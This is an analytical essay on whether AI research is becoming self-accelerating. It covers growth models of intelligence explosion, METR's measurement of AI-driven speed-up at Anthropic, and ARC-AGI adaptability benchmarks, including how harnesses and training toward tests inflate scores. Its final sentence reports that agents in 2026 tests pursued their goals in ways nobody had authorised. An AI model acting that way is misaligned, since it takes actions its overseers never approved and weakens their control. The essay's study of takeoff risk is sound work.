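Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI that can do research can spend its effort on better algorithms or faster hardware for itself, and he called the gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1 the reaction grows exponentially. In Chicago k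 was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before the physicists shut the reactor down.

The speed of the reaction depended on delays as well as on k. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and without them k would have been just below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI development also has delays. A company can use a better training method in its next model, but a better chip design has to wait for a factory.

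Yudkowsky described how self-improvement would proceed at different returns. If performance grows only as the logarithm of the work put in, self-improvement soon stalls. For example, 1,000 units of work yield ln(1,000), or 6.908, units of improvement. Adding these to the original work and calculating again gives 6.915, and further rounds hardly change the result. If the return is close to 1, AI speeds up the world economy gradually, much as human inventors have done by building on earlier discoveries. If it is well above 1, the first system to reach that point improves very quickly.

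One argument for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution apparently didn't need exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky admitted that this argument drastically simplifies the matter. Also, the obstacles for engineers may differ from those for natural selection. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could yet calculate the return for AI precisely, because nobody understands thinking as well as the Chicago physicists understood neutrons.

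### The growth equation

Growth economists have an equation that makes these possibilities precise:

dA/dt = c × A^φ × R^λ

- A is the level of technology, here the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
- R is the research effort.
- φ (phi) is the effect of existing technology on further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if they have used up the easy ones.
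- λ (lambda) is the effect of extra effort. With a λ of 0.5, four times the effort gives twice the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- c is a constant that sets the pace.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A, and letting c absorb the constant of proportion, gives dA/dt = c × A^(φ+λ). Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

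growth rate = c × A^(φ+λ−1)

If φ + λ is 1, the exponent is zero and the growth rate is constant, so A grows exponentially. If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so A still grows without limit but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the sum is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. In all three cases, each doubling takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the one before it.

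The table gives A when it starts at 1 and the first doubling takes four months.

| Time passed | φ + λ = 0.8 | φ + λ = 1 | φ + λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 months | 6.3 | 8 | 11.7 |
| 24 months | 24 | 64 | about 1,800 |
| 30 months | 42 | 181 | about 48 million |
| 31 months | 46 | 215 | infinite |

With a sum of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.871 times as long as the last. The first takes 4 months, so all the doublings together take 4 / (1 − 0.871), or about 31 months. The same kind of series made the forecasters' curves diverge.

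No real system would follow the last column to its end. The 22nd doubling would take less than a week, and the 36th less than a day. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which is roughly one every month or two. Capability can't double weekly if most of each gain has to wait for a new training run. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions typically turn such growth into an S-curve long before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when those frictions will begin to matter for AI. The model can therefore help us work out whether growth should speed up, but it is almost no use for predicting when an explosion would happen.

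The result also depends on the unit of A. The derivation assumed that a system with twice the A does twice the research, which may not hold when A is a time horizon or an ECI score. Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7. If research effort rises in proportion to A, the sum φ + λ is 1.2 and growth explodes. If effort rises only as the square root of A, λ is effectively halved to 0.35, so the sum is 0.85 and growth slows.

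### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad is sceptical of explosive growth partly because research usually runs into diminishing returns. He compares it to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, and those that remain are deeper and shrewder. Drug research produced more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar of research bought about half as much growth as before.

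Thorstad's closest comparison with AI is the computer chip. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues examined Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. As Thorstad reports, research productivity in semiconductors, meaning growth per unit of research effort, fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Manufacturers kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, while most others think it has already ended.

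The figures show diminishing returns, but growth could still accelerate with feedback. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years. An 18-fold increase in effort is 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort supported about five doublings of capacity. In the feedback model, effort doubles whenever A doubles, and growth accelerates as long as each doubling of effort supports more than one further doubling of A. When φ is below 1, the equation gives the number of doublings supported as λ / (1 − φ), which exceeds 1 exactly when φ + λ does. The figure for chips was well above 1, but chips did not design their successors, and better chips did not automatically bring more engineers.

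The same calculation is harder for AI. Genewein and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, or 1.6 doublings, while Ho and colleagues estimated sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. If the research effort behind these gains doubled each year, each doubling of effort produced 1.6 or 2.6 doublings of efficiency, both above 1. If effort quadrupled each year, the figures are 0.8 and 1.3. Outsiders know too little about research effort inside AI companies to tell whether the true figure is above or below 1.

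Thorstad's argument is also weaker if AI can increase research effort much faster than people can. The 18-fold increase in research effort on chips implies growth of about 7% a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year, so a constant budget would run at least four times as many copies of the same AI researcher each year. The copies might duplicate one another's work, which a low λ would represent, but λ would have to be very low to cancel such a large difference in growth rates.

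Thorstad also argues that the burden of proof is on defenders of an intelligence explosion. They need fast growth to continue until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim that a few suggestive considerations can't make credible. He also thinks that anyone who says machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years should explain what they mean by intelligence. That factor equals 25 doublings, one every two years, which looks more like the improvement of computer chips than a measurement of intelligence.

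The burden of proof is a strong objection to any forecast that extends the growth equation through dozens of doublings. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that AI now makes AI research twice as fast, because that claim is about the present and requires only one doubling of research speed.

### Feedback that can't sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop from self-sustaining acceleration, which people often confuse. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output later becomes an input to it, which is arguably true of most technologies and has long been true of AI. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, because it requires AI systems to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Some people assume that fully automating AI research would guarantee such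 acceleration.

The growth equation shows why it might not. Automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and automating the research doesn't by itself supply more chips. Split research effort into labour, L, and compute, K, with exponents chosen for illustration:

dA/dt = c × A^0.5 × L^0.3 × K^0.4

If better AI increased both labour and compute in proportion to A, the exponents would sum to 1.2 and growth would explode. If it increased only labour, the relevant sum would be 0.8. Without more compute from outside, each doubling would then take longer than the last, even with AI doing all the research.

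In practice, compute keeps growing. If it grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too, at a rate where the effect of extra compute exactly balances the diminishing returns. With a fixed human workforce, A grows 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, times as fast as compute. When AI supplies the labour, A grows 0.4/0.2, or 2, times as fast as compute. Automation therefore eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast, but progress doesn't keep accelerating after that. A company that measured a doubling of its pace could be seeing either this limited feedback or the start of an explosion.

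### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how strong the feedback is now comes from Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The study took the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

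According to the passages thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR data on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data METR wanted.

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It shows a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

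Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The philosopher Toby Ord also found a line only 1.4 times as steep, by a different route. According to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump, which he allowed for in his estimate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this doesn't fully answer Ord. Compute can grow at the same average rate over several years and still increase in one large step, and a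 short series that contains the step will look steeper.

METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, but that earlier period is also a problem because developers introduced reasoning models in the middle of it. Epoch AI found that these models started with a jump and improved faster than others. If Anthropic was already moving faster by mid-2025, an average over the whole earlier period understates its pace just before October, and part of the later acceleration continues an older one. Infobae notes that METR itself thought Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

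METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are easy to check. The index could exaggerate progress on other kinds of tasks. However, Rodriguez reports that METR observed mathematics scores had barely accelerated while AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. Using Ord's figure of 1.4 times the old pace instead of a doubling, it would be 1.08 times.

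METR reached this figure partly by elimination. According to Rodriguez, METR thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. She adds that it began around October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code by itself for hours at a time. This timing is weaker evidence of AI's role than it seems, because METR also thought that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If so, AI's share would have had to grow during 2026 as those causes faded. That is possible, and Rodriguez reports that Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research work early in the year but about a quarter of it by August, under human supervision.

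Staff estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reported that, in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they were without assistance, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

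Under the growth equation, a large gain for individuals can become a much smaller one for the company. With the labour exponent of 0.3 from the earlier example, and compute unchanged, 12 times the effective labour makes progress 2.1 times as fast. Four times the labour makes it 1.5 times as fast, and twice the labour 1.2 times. The 12-fold figure is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but so is a much smaller productivity gain combined with some other cause.

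Code output is a more objective measure than a poll, but it is also hard to convert into a gain in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argued that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. In one simple model, research output is proportional to the square root of coding times the square root of everything else, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions. The assumption about quality is the easiest to doubt, because agents may write far more code than a task needs.

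In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. If that is right, and labour matters only as much as in the example, assistance from Mythos raised the pace by less than half, and a doubling would require newer models or another cause.

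Some of the progress attributed to AI comes from a larger research budget, because Anthropic pays for the computing that its agents use. A company that spent ten times as much on agents of unchanged ability would probably speed up too, but only once, unless it kept increasing the budget. METR could see Anthropic's spending on agents, but the public can't tell how much of the 80% came from better agents and how much from running more of them.

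### Evidence that readers can't check

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued, in the statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

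The redactions limit the debate over Ord's objection. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were only the unredacted part of the case and not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but outsiders can't test his reply because it rests on redacted evidence. Even METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen that evidence were unsure how to interpret it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced.

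METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, as thezvi notes, so their judgment didn't simply confirm what they already believed. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and later said he had been seriously wrong. The rough size of the acceleration therefore deserves some trust, but the 80% share deserves less because it is a guess whose basis remains mostly undisclosed.

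Anthropic's estimates rose through the autumn. The company had set a warning threshold of two years of progress in one year. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

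KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line. In September the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the later report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR got a higher figure partly because it included newer unreleased models. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market launch now says that the company has crossed the line.

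Crossing the threshold doesn't make the acceleration self-sustaining. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress within a year, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. The definition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also requires knowing what would happen if Anthropic's compute stopped growing, which METR didn't observe.

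Later measurements could still distinguish the two kinds of feedback. In the explosive model, where the sum is 1.2, the pace doubles after 15 months, again after another 8 and again after another 4. In the example where compute comes from outside, the pace rises and levels off near 2.5 times its old level. If the AECI tracks doublings of A, a pace well above three times the old one by the end of 2027 would be hard to reconcile with the outside-compute example, and a pace that settled at about twice the old one would be evidence against the explosive model.

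## Testing whether adaptability rises with capability

METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, and a system can improve at those without getting better at unfamiliar ones. Tests of adaptability may measure any of three abilities: learning a new task from a few examples or actions, staying accurate when the data change, or continuing to learn after release. A system can have one without the others. For example, a spam filter might stay accurate on a new style of junk mail but learn nothing from the messages its users report.

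### Learning from a few examples

A test of learning needs tasks that the system can't have seen before, a limit on the examples or attempts it gets, and people who try the same tasks under the same conditions. Chollet built the first ARC-AGI test this way in 2019, to go with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour yellow any area enclosed by green lines.

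People average about 30 seconds per puzzle, and two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Language models did far worse for years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3 on ordinary benchmarks, so four years of rising capability brought hardly any of this kind of adaptability.

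Then OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, but the score came from 100 private ones. The foundation's technical report on its newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), attributes the jump to reasoning and adds that models without it still did poorly in March 2026.

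ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people and kept only puzzles that at least two had solved. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results table.

Practice may account for some of this progress. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the private puzzles resemble ones the model has already practised. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the colours that ARC puzzles use for 3 and 6, green and magenta, although the prompt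 contained only the numbers. The model had evidently seen ARC data in training, though nobody outside Google can tell how much that raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games were different, they tested whether one program at most half as long as two separate programs could solve both.

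In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and use it to apply paint until the result matches a picture in the corner. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. The model had identified which action turned the container by its fourth step and which action poured the paint by its sixth, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before applying the paint.

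ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports this failure from a study of 160 runs by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both of which scored below 1%. AI coding agents read the runs and looked for mistakes, so the individual examples are firmer evidence than any count of how often each mistake occurred.

The score for a level compares the number of actions that a person and the AI system needed:

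level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions taken by first-time players who finished the level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an AI system that needs twice as many actions scores 25%. One that needed ten times as many would score 1%, but ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human figure to save money. Beating the human figure earns only a small bonus.

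Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a system matches the human action count on levels 1 and 3, needs twice as many actions on levels 2 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15, or 37%, although it finished four of the five levels.

ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that an ordinary person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

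The choice of human baseline also affects scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. In the April revision, which uses the easier median baseline, the same model scores 0.50%.

### From 0.5% to 100%

The table gives scores from two ARC Prize harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company, while the Provider Adapter uses the memory features each company built for its own models.

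| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores in the last three rows are less certain than the rest because they come from an article on a small technology site, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). His adapter scores for Argon and GPT-6.2 match ARC Prize's list, which doesn't include the harness used. The list has 97.7% for Fable 5.2, presumably from the adapter, since Faisal's Standard score is much lower. Opus 5 might have done better with more testing, because there was time to try only one level of reasoning effort (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*,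 2026).

Steady improvement can look sudden under this kind of scoring, as in the dispute over emergent abilities. Suppose a system has the same chance of finishing each level it reaches and plays as efficiently as a person. Its average score in a five-level game would be 2% if that chance were 20%, 12% if it were 50%, 46% if it were 80% and 83% if it were 95%. The rise in scores from March to September is too large to be an illusion, but the ratio between the scores doesn't measure how much more adaptable the models became.

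General capability was a poor guide to performance on ARC-AGI-3. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 less than one point apart, yet GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 while Anthropic's Fable-class models reached about 20%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Part of that gap comes from a harness that suited OpenAI's models badly, and GPT-5.5 is not quite the same system as GPT-5.5 Pro, but a gap this large still shows that the index misses something.

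ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but Astra's thinking was expensive. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. Astra therefore learned from less experience than people did but cost much more, and adaptability includes both kinds of efficiency.

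### Did the harness or the model adapt?

The Standard harness keeps the notes a model writes alongside its moves but discards its private reasoning after every action. In the version OpenAI examined, it also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a picture of the board takes 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures.

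OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the private games, which are harder for both people and AI, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable, although some coverage used them to rank Sol ahead.

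Chollet accepted OpenAI's main point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. An earlier experiment shows why he excludes such harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. The strategy they supplied raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it didn't apply to another, where the model stayed at 0%.

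TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the scaffolding made the difference for Astra too. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Memory clearly mattered more than the effort setting. But the setting is a strange measure of how much work the model does, because runs at "none" cost more than runs at maximum in both harnesses, and in the Standard harness they scored twice as high as runs at "low".

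The comparison with Sol is more informative, because Sol had the same kind of memory and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. When neither model had that memory, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so the ability to adapt to them came from the model. A person who could solve a game would also play it badly if they forgot their plans after every move. The 99.9% score is the better measure of how well Astra copes with new games in normal use, but the Standard score is better for comparing companies because the test conditions are the same for all of them.

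### Did developers prepare for the test?

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game built from common mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on that kind of game, though his test can't identify what Anthropic trained the model on.

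Systems built for the contest show how much preparation can achieve. A small network that learned which moves would change the picture won a preview competition in 2025. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, when no general model had yet reached even 1% on the full test. Entries to the 2026 competition had to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, which is above Astra's Standard score in September, though on a different private set. A high score is therefore evidence of general adaptability only if the system's developers weren't aiming at the test, which outsiders usually can't check.

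ARC Prize lists models that score similarly to each other on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but differently on ARC-AGI-3. If the first two tests measured a general ability to learn new tasks, these models should also score similarly on the third.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
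| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

Differences between harnesses may explain some of the gaps in the last column, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points. A gap that large probably arises partly because the older puzzles now mostly measure practice, and partly because solving a puzzle with all the evidence in view is a different ability from finding the evidence by experiment.

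Preparation is a weaker explanation for Astra's near-perfect score. The designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, so a model that had practised on imitations of the public games would still have had a lot to work out. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended, though the game is a sequel and so partly familiar.

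### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers measure its effect by scoring many models on two test sets, one that resembles the training data and one that differs from it in a known way, and plotting one score against the other.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues did this for a wide range of image classifiers. On everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife, accuracy on the shifted data rose almost exactly in step with ordinary accuracy. The relation was a straight line after they stretched both scales to spread out the scores near 0% and 100%. The following pairs of accuracies come from an illustrative line of this kind.

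| Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on shifted data | Errors on shifted data for every ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 78% | 2.2 |
| 95% | 87% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 97% | 3.4 |

More accurate models do better on the shifted data, as the adaptability claim predicts, and the percentage-point gap between their ordinary and shifted scores narrows. But a growing share of their remaining errors occurs on the shifted data. A user who judged the most accurate of these models by its ordinary score would underestimate its error rate in new conditions by a factor of more than three.

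The pattern fails for some kinds of shift. Miller and his colleagues found that ordinary accuracy was a much poorer predictor of how well models detected tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital. The relation also did not hold for some artificial distortions of photographs.

OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model that learned from pictures and captions on the web, handled a change of image style far better than a standard classifier did. Both scored 76.2% on the photographs in the ImageNet benchmark, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the standard classifier 25.2%. Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the difference came mainly from the variety of CLIP's training images. Two models with the same capability score can therefore differ greatly in adaptability because of what they trained on.

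Testers often mistake a harder test for one that is merely different. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the private ones in the same harness. The private games are also harder for people, so the drop doesn't show how much the change of games itself affected the model. To separate that effect from difficulty, researchers need scores on both sets from people or from models with different training.

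Outsiders rarely know what a language model was trained on, so researchers often write new questions in the style of an old benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for school arithmetic in 2024. Several families of models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones, but the scores of the strongest models of the time fell very little.

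New questions of a known type are a mild shift, and the failures in 2026 occurred on tasks with less familiar rules. GPT-5.5 mistook an ARC-AGI-3 game about combining keys for the arcade game *Breakout* and wasted its moves on the wrong theory. Models also likened other unfamiliar games to *Tetris* or *Pong*. These models scored below 1%, and Astra evidently made far fewer such mistakes. Still, a newer model did worse than its predecessor on an unusual combination of rules in Witness, which is a reason not to assume that every form of robustness improves together.

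### Learning after release

To test whether a system keeps learning, researchers give it a long sequence of tasks and check whether experience makes later tasks easier, whether it retains old skills, and whether it still learns as quickly as a fresh copy. Without comparing it to a fresh copy, they could mistake an easier run of tasks for learning.

A released language model does most of its learning within its context window, the text it can take into account at once. If a prompt defines three invented words, the model can use them correctly because each prediction depends on the text before it. The numbers inside the model don't change, so it loses the definitions once they leave the window, and this learning shouldn't be counted as lasting improvement. Astra's notes and retained reasoning let it learn an ARC-AGI-3 game over many moves, but the test doesn't measure whether playing fifty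 games makes the next one easier.

An agent can also store what it has learned in files. In another harness, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 competition's prize for papers with a method that lets a model use code to search a complete record of what it saw and did.

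Files outlast the context window, but an agent has to find the right ones and recognise that they apply. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on sequences of related tasks with databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. Giving the agents records of their earlier attempts had limited benefit, because many were irrelevant and they filled up the context window.

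Continuing to train a model while it is in use would make its learning permanent, but ordinary training methods work poorly on a long series of new tasks. New training overwrites old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The network also gradually becomes worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model. They prevented the decline by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values.

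These networks were far smaller than today's language models and were trained on one task at a time, whereas developers train language models on a broad mixture. The result therefore doesn't show that language models are losing plasticity, only that a network that learns one task well may not be able to keep learning indefinitely. Customers may not notice this limitation if a company releases a better model every few months, because the product improves even if no single model learns anything after release.

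### Does scale bring adaptability?

The best argument that adaptability rises with capability is that varied training rewards general methods. A network trained on only a few problems can do well by memorising them. As the variety grows, memorising becomes harder, and working out each answer from the evidence provided becomes more useful.

In a small-scale experiment in 2023, Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained networks on numerical problems that required inferring a hidden rule from examples, and varied how many different rules the training contained. Below a certain number of rules, the networks failed on new ones and treated every problem as if it followed a rule from training. Above that number, they handled new rules about as well as a standard statistical method designed for such problems. If something similar happens in large models, companies that train on more kinds of problem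 will get models that are better at learning new ones, even without aiming for this.

CLIP's robustness fits this argument, but early scores on ARC-AGI-1 count against a simple version of it. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers greatly increased both the size and the variety of training, yet the score rose by only five percentage points. The extra capability became adaptability only after developers trained models to reason. Scale may still have been necessary, because a weak model has little to reason with.

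The best argument that adaptability does not rise with capability is that companies improve models' reasoning by rewarding results that a program can check. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and receive exact feedback on whether they are right. People can reason about things they know little about, but on this account the models' reasoning remains tied to their training data. Developers would have to pay to train models for each new field separately.

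When the foundation published this argument, every leading model scored below 1% on its games. Astra's result half a year later is strong evidence against the claim about knowledge, since the games require almost none. It does not refute the claim about checking, because a program can tell immediately whether a player has finished a level, and a company could generate thousands of practice games. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. Adaptability is also not good in itself, since agents in 2026 tests pursued their goals flexibly in ways nobody had authorised.

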